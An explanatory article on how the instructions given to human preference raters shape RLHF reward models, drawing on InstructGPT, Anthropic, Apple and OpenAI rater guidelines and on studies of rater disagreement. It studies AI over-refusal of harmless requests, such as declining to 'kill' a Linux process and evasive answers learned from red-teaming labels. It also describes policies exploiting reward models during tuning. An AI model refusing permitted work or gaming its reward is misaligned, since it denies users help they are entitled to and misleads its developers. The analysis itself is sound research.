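# How the instructions given to preference raters shape reward models, and whether they reward long, fluent or needlessly refusing answers

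## How a rater's judgment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using judgments about its answers. The model first learns to continue text from the internet, then learns from example dialogues to reply to requests. Next, people or other language models compare its answers and pick the better ones. A second model learns to predict those choices, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) notes that GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2 had all been trained with some version of this method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one of several training stages used today, and the one that mainly shapes style.

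Raters compare the answers using a rubric, a set of written instructions that lists what to judge, such as correctness, safety, tone or compliance with the developer's content rules. Lambert lists wordiness, confidence without substance and the refusal of harmless requests among the signs of excessive tuning. The rubrics may cause reward models to favour long, fluent or needlessly refusing answers, or these tendencies may come from elsewhere in the process.

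### One prompt, two answers

Lambert describes asking how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, as a common test of early chat models, and reproduces a reply that declines to harm processes "or any other living being". Suppose a user asks this and a model generates two answers. Answer A gives the command in two lines. Answer B declines on ethical grounds, recommends the documentation, and adds three polite paragraphs about monitoring memory use.

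A rater reads both answers against a rubric that asks for correct, useful and safe replies, and chooses one. The two answers and a label recording the choice form a preference pair. A rater who knows Linux will choose A. A hurried rater who notices the word "kill" and thinks of the safety criterion may choose B. In either case, the label doesn't record the reason. It also only compares the two answers, so the rater marks one as chosen even when both are wrong.

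Developers often collect more than two answers per prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. A human label costs a dollar or more by Lambert's estimate, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent, so many developers use language models for some or all of the rating.

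### The reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to give any answer a numerical score. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Since the labels contain only choices, the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It gives the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B as

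P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it computes a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

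loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the chosen answer is one point ahead, the loss is about 0.31. When it is one point behind, the loss is about 1.31, and training on that pair changes the scores nearly three times as strongly. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good under the rubric, but raters choose the longer kind 73% of the time. The scores that best fit those labels put the longer kind one point ahead. The loss is calculated the same way whether a preference came from the rubric or from the raters themselves.

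The formula rests on the assumptions that every answer has a fixed true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between a rater's biases on two answers varies randomly around zero (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). Under the last assumption, individual quirks cancel out over many raters. A bias that most raters share does not cancel out and becomes part of the fitted score.

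Sun and colleagues also point out that there is little evidence about any single answer. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared with just one other answer, once. Without repeated comparisons, the reward model has to estimate an answer's value from features it shares with other answers, which can include length, a confident tone or an opening apology.

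### Tuning against the score

The language model under tuning is called the policy. (The developer's written rules on what a model may say are a different thing, and go by the name of content policy here.) The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as a score minus a penalty. In slightly simplified notation, training maximizes the average of

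r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the price of drift. The penalty keeps the policy among the sort of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. Without it, Casper and colleagues report, models under this kind of training often end up producing nonsense.

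The objective has an exact best solution, in which each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and the reward model scores the longer one 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to raters choosing it 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy makes the longer answer e² times as probable as the shorter one, or about 88% against 12%. With β at 1, the split would match the raters' 55 to 45. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but a weak penalty still amplifies small preferences.

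Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, inverts this relation and uses β log(π/π_ref) as an answer's score. Developers put that score into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so any bias in the labels reaches the policy directly.

### Forms a rubric can take

With the simplest rubric, raters make one overall choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters are commonly asked "which output is better" with little further instruction, so they must decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy against, say, reassurance. In some interfaces, raters also mark how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, on a scale of five or eight steps. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this rating to a simple choice before training.

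When comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, the kind of answer that raters value less on average can win more often. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. Raters always value one kind of answer at 1. They value another kind at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 when they overlook it. The second kind averages 4 but loses 60% of its comparisons with the first. A merit that takes effort to see, such as a correct but unobvious step in a proof, is therefore at a disadvantage against an obvious one.

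With numerical ratings, raters score each answer separately. In Lambert's example, a 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and a 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. Developers can make a preference pair by matching the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Ratings carry more information than choices between answers, but people find them harder to give, and one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. Ratings also combine several qualities in one number, so a 3 may mean a clear answer with a mistake or a correct one that is hard to follow.

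Other rubrics split the judgment into dimensions, which are single qualities that raters score separately. The InstructGPT raters gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and also answered yes-or-no questions about problems such as fabricated information and violent content. Separate scores show where an answer fell short, but someone has to decide how to combine them.

The most specific form is a checklist for a single prompt, and Lambert uses the word "rubric" only for this. One of his examples is a ten-item checklist for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts from different cultures. Some items are tagged "Hard Rule" and are close to verifiable, such as whether the answer names exactly five artifacts. Others are tagged "Principle" and concern manner: clear organization, engaging language and no irrelevant detail. Usually one language model writes the checklist and another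 applies it, and the resulting score can serve directly as the reward, without a model of human choices.

### Length bias, fluency bias and over-refusal

A reward model has a length bias if it gives longer answers higher scores when they are no better. Longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for, so a reward model can favor them without being biased. Showing a bias requires comparing answers of equal quality, and quality is difficult to measure.

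Fluency bias is the corresponding error for surface qualities. A reward model with this bias gives a higher score for smooth prose, a confident tone or tidy formatting when the content is no better. However, the curator's checklist explicitly includes engaging language, so a reward model that gives some credit for it is doing what the developers specified. It is in error if it gives polish more credit than they intended or lets polish make up for a false statement.

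Over-refusal means declining or evading a request that the developer's content policy allows. Declining to help with a bomb is not over-refusal if the content policy forbids such help. Over-refusal is a fault in the trained model's behaviour, and the corresponding fault in the reward model is scoring a refusal above a good answer to a permitted request. Not every needless refusal in a finished product comes from the labels. In the Linux case and a similar one from Claude 2.1, Lambert also points to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

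In all three cases the reward model relies on a spurious feature, a property that predicts the raters' choices but isn't what the rubric was meant to reward. The three features can also push scores in opposite directions. The refusal in the Linux example is long and polished, but many refusals are a single sentence, and a reward model with a strong length bias would give those lower scores.

### Where a bias can enter

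*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) divides a preference dataset into prompts, the answers generated for each prompt, and the labels raters give those answers. Of the four possible causes of bias, the wording of the rubric and the raters' habits affect the labels. The third is the set of answers raters have to choose from. The fourth, optimization, has an effect only after the dataset is complete.

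What a reward model can learn from raters depends on how the answers they compare differ. If both answers to every prompt are equally long, the labels contain no information about whether raters prefer longer answers. Movva and colleagues call a feature that does vary within pairs a measurable preference. They compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations that touch on their values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models with settings that favour variety, and the answers in a pair tended to differ in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed mostly in content. A reward model could therefore learn far more about refusals from PRISM, even though the instruction was the same. Careful raters also can't prevent a reward model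 from rewarding one feature because it tends to occur with another. If confident answers tend to be correct, for example, labels given purely for correctness will also raise the score for confidence.

Raters have habitual preferences that nobody wrote down. Lambert counts biases toward wordiness and formatting among these. He says they often fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give, though he considers them easier to detect and correct than flattery. Such habits have plenty of room to affect ratings, since Casper and colleagues report that raters in three well-known projects agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. Showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in length would reveal whether length alone affects their choices.

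Optimization can add or enlarge a bias even when the reward model predicts raters well on ordinary answers. Tuning pushes the policy toward whatever scores highly, including answers unlike any that raters saw. Lambert recounts an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned a policy against only one of them. Scores from both models rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the model used for tuning no longer carried over to the other model. If a policy's answers grow longer during tuning while the reward model still scores a fixed set of answers the same way, the optimizer is exploiting a preference the reward model already had, and rewriting the rubric may not be the most direct remedy.

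The wording of instructions can favour length without mentioning it. Lambert reproduces a prompt that tells a language model how to write checklists for science questions: 7 to 20 items, credit for optional extras such as "style or extra depth", and an item on conciseness only if brevity is valued. An answer that covers more material has more chances to earn points under such a scheme, and the rater who awards them is following instructions. One could isolate the effect by giving comparable raters the same pairs under two versions of a rubric, fitting a reward model to each set of labels, and comparing the scores. Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2023 and found no public research on how the framing of raters' instructions affects the result.

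## What raters have been told to look for

Most of the rubrics that developers have published or journalists have obtained list helpfulness, accuracy and safety as the qualities to look for. They differ more in how raters should handle conflicts between these qualities. A rater choosing between a full answer with a small mistake and a brief one with none needs to know whether helpfulness or accuracy matters more, but developers have often left part of that decision to the rater.

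### InstructGPT and its two orders of priority

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. When these raters labelled the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned from labels that ranked helpfulness highest. In the final evaluation, OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers said this second order reflected what they "really care about", but that using it in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

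Appendix B.2 of the paper contains part of the instructions for the final evaluation. Under these instructions, a helpful answer follows the user's intention, uses clear language and addresses the question the user meant to ask. A truthful answer invents nothing and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer treats people with respect, avoids bad real-world advice, and contains sexual or violent material only if the user asked for it.

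OpenAI mentions length once, in its list of helpful behaviour, where it asks for answers that are not "overly long or rambling" and don't repeat the question. It sets no word limit. Because length counts only as part of helpfulness, which ranked last in this evaluation, a rambling answer could still beat a concise one that was less accurate. In one example, OpenAI treats hedging as a way of misleading the user. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise instead of replying that the matter is not totally clear.

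When the criteria conflicted, raters were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. The exception was when the other answer was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if the task did not make clear which one that was. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

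Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. One answer gives complete instructions with a small mistake, and the other politely declines. The general rule favours the refusal because it contains nothing false or harmful, but the exception applies, so the rater should choose the instructions. Now suppose the user asks how to treat mild sunburn, and the full answer again has a small mistake. The exception doesn't cover medical advice, so a rater who follows the rule should choose the refusal. Under the order of priorities that OpenAI used for training, the full answer would normally rank higher in both cases. The printed rules don't mention refusals, yet they can lead a rater to reward a needless one. A rater could still choose the full answer on sunburn by thinking about the customer assistant, and OpenAI told raters that in the end they should use their best judgment.

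The InstructGPT researchers were exploring ways to make a model sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training, particularly by teaching it to refuse certain instructions. They warned that models might generalize too far and "refuse innocuous instructions". They also noted that risk varies by application, so developers would probably want to adjust what a model refuses when they deploy it. OpenAI had not yet made this change to the training labels, so the warning isn't evidence that the InstructGPT labels produced over-refusal.

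Early in the project, OpenAI asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", which forced them to speculate about how someone might eventually use it. The researchers replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Raters can answer these mostly by reading the text, with less guessing about the user.

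How researchers handle ties affects what a reward model can learn about length. In its labeling interface, OpenAI encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as ties, but the researchers dropped the ties before training the reward model. This removed any ties between long and short answers, which are direct evidence that the extra length added nothing. The trained models sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, although the paper's results don't show how much of that came from the labels.

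A second set of instructions covered a test in which models continued a sentence that might be offensive. If both continuations were plausible, raters were to prefer the less toxic one, even when the other read slightly better. That rule leaves less to judgment than the exception for helpful answers. But the instructions give a scale of 0 to 2 for continuity, meaning how naturally the text carries on, and then describe scores of 1, 4 and 7.

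All 19 raters who answered a survey said it was clear what they were supposed to do, but the raters who labelled the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Anthropic's separate questions about help and harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF data (for "helpful and harmless"). Anthropic collected separate sets of conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, and didn't ask anyone to weigh the two against each other. For the helpfulness set, crowdworkers asked a model for help or advice, or gave it a task, and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful responses, a practice called red teaming, and chose the *more harmful* response. A developer who wants a harmless model then treats the response they didn't choose as the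 better one. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

This method avoids the long list of exceptions that OpenAI needed, but no instruction sets how much risk is acceptable for a given amount of help. The reward model learns that trade-off from the data, so it depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer includes and which prompts they cover. Crowdworkers have no reason to credit a response for being useful in a red-teaming comparison, and models learned to give evasive answers from such labels, as a later section discusses.

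Anthropic discarded comparisons in which crowdworkers marked the weakest available preference. This removed many near-random choices, but also cases in which a crowdworker saw almost no difference, much as OpenAI's removal of ties did.

Because a crowdworker's choices shaped the rest of the conversation, the reversed question also tended to make conversations in the red-teaming set get worse, while those in the helpfulness set tended to get better. Anthropic's researchers chose this design so that people could fully trick and exploit the models, which suited their other work on harmful behaviour. They came to believe that it made training a model to be both helpful and harmless more difficult, and recommended that others have users mainly choose the response that improves the conversation.

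### Apple's leaked guide

Apple gave its raters far more detail. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* summarizes a confidential 170-page guide to rating a digital assistant's answers, dated January 27 and leaked in 2025. Raters first check whether the user's request is clear, appropriate or potentially harmful. They then score each answer on following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Finally, they compare two answers and give a single overall verdict, marking one as slightly better, better or much better, or the two as the same.

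Apple treats overly short answers as a fault, as well as overly long ones. Raters grade concision as good, acceptable or bad, and may grade a long answer as good if it is relevant and free of distractions. When the user sets a word count, raters tolerate a deviation of about 5%. The rating software won't accept the highest satisfaction score for an overly verbose answer. However, Apple also counts "nice-to-have extras" towards satisfaction, along with clean bullet points and numbered lists. The guide therefore gives raters reasons to mark a long, well-organized answer either up or down.

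Apple tells raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, even when the competing answer is more eloquent or better formatted, which is a direct instruction against fluency bias. Search Engine Land also reports that an emotionally aware answer might outrank a perfectly accurate one if it serves the user better in context. The two instructions are compatible if the emotionally aware answer is also accurate, but if it contains a minor error, the rater has to decide how much the error matters.

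An answer that refuses a task without reason gets the lowest grade for following instructions, while a polite refusal of an unsafe or out-of-scope request counts in the answer's favour. Judging a refusal is harder when the rater isn't sure whether the request is safe. Apple has a grade of "Maybe Harmful" for ambiguous answers, and the software blocks the highest satisfaction score for anything even slightly harmful. If a rater grades the useful answer "Maybe Harmful", a refusal has the advantage because harmlessness takes priority, even if the same rater considers the refusal excessive. The penalty for needless refusal therefore works best when the request is plainly harmless.

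According to Search Engine Land's summary of Apple's list of harms, raters flag anything related to Apple's brand, company news, people or products, alongside hate speech and encouragement of suicide. If taken literally, this would make an ordinary answer about an iPhone count as harmful. A model that learned to avoid questions about Apple products would then be following Apple's rubric, even if Apple's content policy allowed those questions.

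Apple also revised the guide often. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) dates version 3.1 to September 23, 2024 and version 3.2 to November 11. The January document is version 3.3. AppleInsider describes another revision in March 2025, which Politico presented as an attempt to appease President Trump. Apple and its subcontractor Transperfect denied that it was a change of policy. OpenAI also changed the InstructGPT instructions during labelling when raters found them confusing or inconsistent. A reward model trained on labels from several versions learns from a mixture of rubrics, so comparing its scores with the latest version may be misleading.

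### OpenAI's reviewers in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked instruction guides that reviewers read the user's prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of generated responses. Writing the summary may help against needless refusal, because a reviewer who has just written that the user wants to stop a frozen program will find it harder to reward an answer that refuses over the word "kill".

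In one of the guides, OpenAI defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Reviewers must judge how much warmth is appropriate. OpenAI also wants less sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, so reviewers have to decide whether a reassuring first sentence is warm or sycophantic.

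According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers look for condescending language, emojis and excessive "AI-speak", or stock chatbot phrasing. The chatbot may say it found some information, but may not pretend to be a chef or claim to know how the user feels. These rules target surface habits that a fluency bias would reward. A reviewer told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that the rules constantly change and often conflict.

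OpenAI's definition of an excellent response includes accuracy, but Tech Times UK reports that Project Lily does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check it. If so, a polished answer with a subtle error could get a high rating in this project, and OpenAI would need the other teams' results to correct that rating. Cox reports that the guides also tell reviewers to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns. Other people may therefore handle some of the requests that test the boundary between a proper refusal and a needless one.

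A company may also collect ratings without using them to train a reward model. Google has thousands of contract workers who rate the output of its chatbot Gemini and other products, some with a ten-minute limit per task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a Guardian report in which Google said that these workers' scores do not directly affect its models. Rules for raters show what a company wants to measure, but their effect on the tuned model depends on how the company uses the ratings.

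### Rules about permitted content

Some documents deal mainly with what a chatbot may say. The magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to help train models such as Anthropic's Claude; Futurism reports that they were last updated in July 2024. Under these guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda, but it may answer a request for a good joke about gay people if the joke is not insulting. Surge reasons that the user could be looking for inoffensive humour. These examples show raters that a chatbot should not reject a request just because of its subject, though raters still have to guess what the user intends.

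Meta's rules appear in a leaked document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to a Reuters report quoted by Willison (2025), the document defines which chatbot behaviours Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train the company's products. The rules allowed false medical information and "sensual" chats with children. Raters can use such rules to check whether an answer is acceptable, but not to decide which of two acceptable answers is better, and a refusal and a useful reply may both be acceptable.

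OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour as the Model Spec. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI (2025) had replaced "extra caution" with "safe completion", an answer that gives as much help as is safe. In both versions, OpenAI also recommends expressing uncertainty to limit the damage from errors. A rater applying these rules would treat refusal as an exception that needs a reason, and would not penalize an answer merely for being partial. But the Model Spec is a content policy, and OpenAI would still have to turn it into instructions for comparing two answers.

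The table compares the instructions that ask raters to choose between answers or to rate them overall.

| Source | Criteria named | Order of priority | Length or unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labels (2022) | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | Helpfulness first | The paper prints only the evaluation wording |
| InstructGPT, final evaluation (2022) | Helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | Truthfulness and harmlessness first, with an exception for much more helpful answers | Overlong answers count as less helpful; the printed excerpt has no rule on refusal |
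| Anthropic, HH-RLHF (2022) | Helpfulness in one set, harmfulness in the other | None, because raters judged them separately | Neither is part of the basic question put to crowdworkers |
| Apple, version 3.3 (2025) | Following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness, satisfaction | Truthfulness and harmlessness first | Both: raters mark down answers that are too long or too short, and refusals without reason |
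| OpenAI, Project Lily (2026) | Understanding of intent, helpfulness, accuracy, style | A reviewer describes rules that frequently clash | Reported checks include AI-speak, emojis, condescension and sycophancy |

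## How raters decide when the instructions do not settle the case

Even a long rubric leaves decisions to the rater. Apple's raters must weigh a small error against a kind tone, and OpenAI's reviewers must decide how much warmth is too much. This room for judgment is called rater discretion. Buyl and colleagues borrowed the idea from legal writing about judges, who also apply general principles to cases nobody foresaw. To measure discretion, they work out which answer in a preference pair each written principle favours.

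Consensus means that at least one principle favours one answer and no principle favours the other. In one example, the principles are to be helpful, avoid harm and refer to experts, and the rater compares "911" with "You should call the emergency telephone number". "911" does better because it gives the number, so the rater doesn't need to use their own judgement.

Principles conflict when at least two of them favour different answers. For example, "Take an aspirin" does better on helpfulness, but "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts. The rater then has to decide which principle matters more.

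Indifference means that no principle favours either answer. Suppose two answers give the same correct instructions for boiling an egg, one as a paragraph and one as a bulleted list. None of the three principles favours either one, so a rater who has to choose will rely on something else, such as a preference for lists.

Raters are most likely to prefer a needless refusal when the rubric's criteria conflict, because a refusal tends to do well on safety and badly on helpfulness. Length and polish probably matter most when the rubric gives raters no other reason to choose.

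### Labels that go against the principles

Buyl and colleagues applied these definitions to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF (2,354 pairs) and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University (16,422 pairs). They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project that asked the public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The principles include being as helpful as possible, not posing as a professional adviser, and giving information only when very confident of it. For each principle separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer followed it better, with the option of choosing neither. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and dropped the few cases in which the order changed the judgment.

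The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed on the better response or favored neither. When they agreed, the human label went against them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call this share "arbitrariness".

They then used the conflicts to estimate raters' priorities. They applied the Bradley-Terry model to the principles, giving each a weight w, so that the probability of a rater siding with principle c over principle d is σ(w_c − w_d). In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low. This ranking suits data about harm, but it can also let an evasive answer win. In one pair, a user asks whether people are still trying to convict Trump for inciting a riot, and the rater chose a reply that called the question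 too broad over one that said yes. GPT-4o labelled three principles as favouring the evasive reply and only obedience as favouring the direct one.

The table compares the raters with reward models that the researchers trained on the same data, and with two language models before and after tuning against those reward models. The last two columns give the percentage of principle pairs that a model ranks in the opposite order from the human raters. A ranking unrelated to theirs would reverse about 50% of the pairs.

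| Who judged | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU-SafeRLHF | Priorities reversed, HH-RLHF | Priorities reversed, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model from Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model from Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
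| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

The reward models learned most of the raters' priorities. They went against a consensus somewhat less often than the raters did, as one would expect if individual raters' errors cancelled out in training.

Tuning left both models' priorities about as far from the raters' as before, or slightly further. But the researchers measured a model's priorities by asking it which of two answers was better, whereas RLHF changes the answers a model writes. A chatbot could learn to write answers that raters like and still be a poor judge of other people's answers. Llama-3 8B disagreed with the HH-RLHF consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may have been unable to do the task.

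A more serious weakness of the 28.9% figure is that nobody had given the raters these 21 principles. The HH-RLHF raters mostly followed their own intuitions about harm, and a rater with a sensible standard that isn't on the list would count as arbitrary. A consensus can also rest on a single principle. If one principle favors the answer that sounds less like professional advice and the other 20 favor neither answer, a rater who chooses the one that sounds more like professional advice has gone against a consensus.

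GPT-4o's readings are open to dispute too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with GPT-4o's consensus in 9.3% of HH-RLHF cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, so part of the human raters' 28.9% disagreement may come from how GPT-4o read the principles. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF raters only 63% of the time, so disagreement at this rate is unremarkable. The 28.9% figure shows how poorly a plausible list of principles predicts the labels, but it is weak evidence of how carefully the raters worked. A developer who publishes such a list and trains on data like this should still worry, because the labels may reward something other than those principles.

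### What raters disagree about

Discretion is easier to see when several people judge the same pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two such datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, the study found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

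The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
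| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters compared answers of 356 and 53 words. People differ on whether they want a full answer to such a question. If raters were split evenly, a reward model would learn nothing about length from their labels, but even a small majority is enough to create a bias, which tuning can then amplify.

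These causes are the researchers' interpretations, because the raters did not report why they disagreed. Three of the researchers labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset and agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A large difference in length is also easier to notice than a subtle difference in accuracy, which may have raised the count for verbosity.

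Reward models mostly fail to reflect splits among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. A policy tuned against such a model would be rewarded for the length or degree of caution that one group of raters preferred, almost as much as if all raters had agreed.

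The researchers address this with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. On MultiPref, it predicted individual preferences as well as a standard model did (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at identifying pairs of answers that divided raters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.615 at this task and the standard model scored 0.458. A developer could use it to find these pairs and decide what to do with them, but it is still a weak detector.

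When human raters had disagreed over whether an answer should comply or refuse, a language model used as the rater preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. This preference would discourage over-refusal, but it would also penalize refusals in doubtful cases where a developer's content policy calls for them.

### Scores and comparisons give different labels

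The same criteria can also produce different labels depending on whether raters score answers one by one or compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 based on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Separately, raters compared pairs of the same answers using the same criteria. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scoring answer also won the comparison.

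The two methods gave different results in about 59% of 500 human comparisons. Most of these mismatches were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all comparisons). The methods produced opposite winners in 14% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

Some of that third is disagreement between people. On comparisons, a human rater matched the majority verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time. But differences between people can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5-Turbo also contradicted itself. It judged 42,000 comparisons in both formats and chose opposite winners in 38% of the cases where both formats produced a winner.

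The researchers asked raters for their reasons and found that the format had changed what they paid attention to. In one case, raters comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. According to the paper's abstract, however, raters favoured dense answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Neither format favoured longer answers in this data, although Alpaca's answers were all short.

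Whether the feedback came as scores or comparisons also affected the tuned system. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people compared the answers, Alpaca beat a reference model 33.9% of the time without this selection, 39.2% with the score-trained model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained model. When people scored the answers instead, the comparison-trained model lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points against 5 for the score-trained model. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

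### Preferences formed on the spot

Raters may also have no settled preference for a rubric to draw out. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of research on opinion surveys to preference data. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. It partly reflects the person's values, but a different wording could have produced a different choice.

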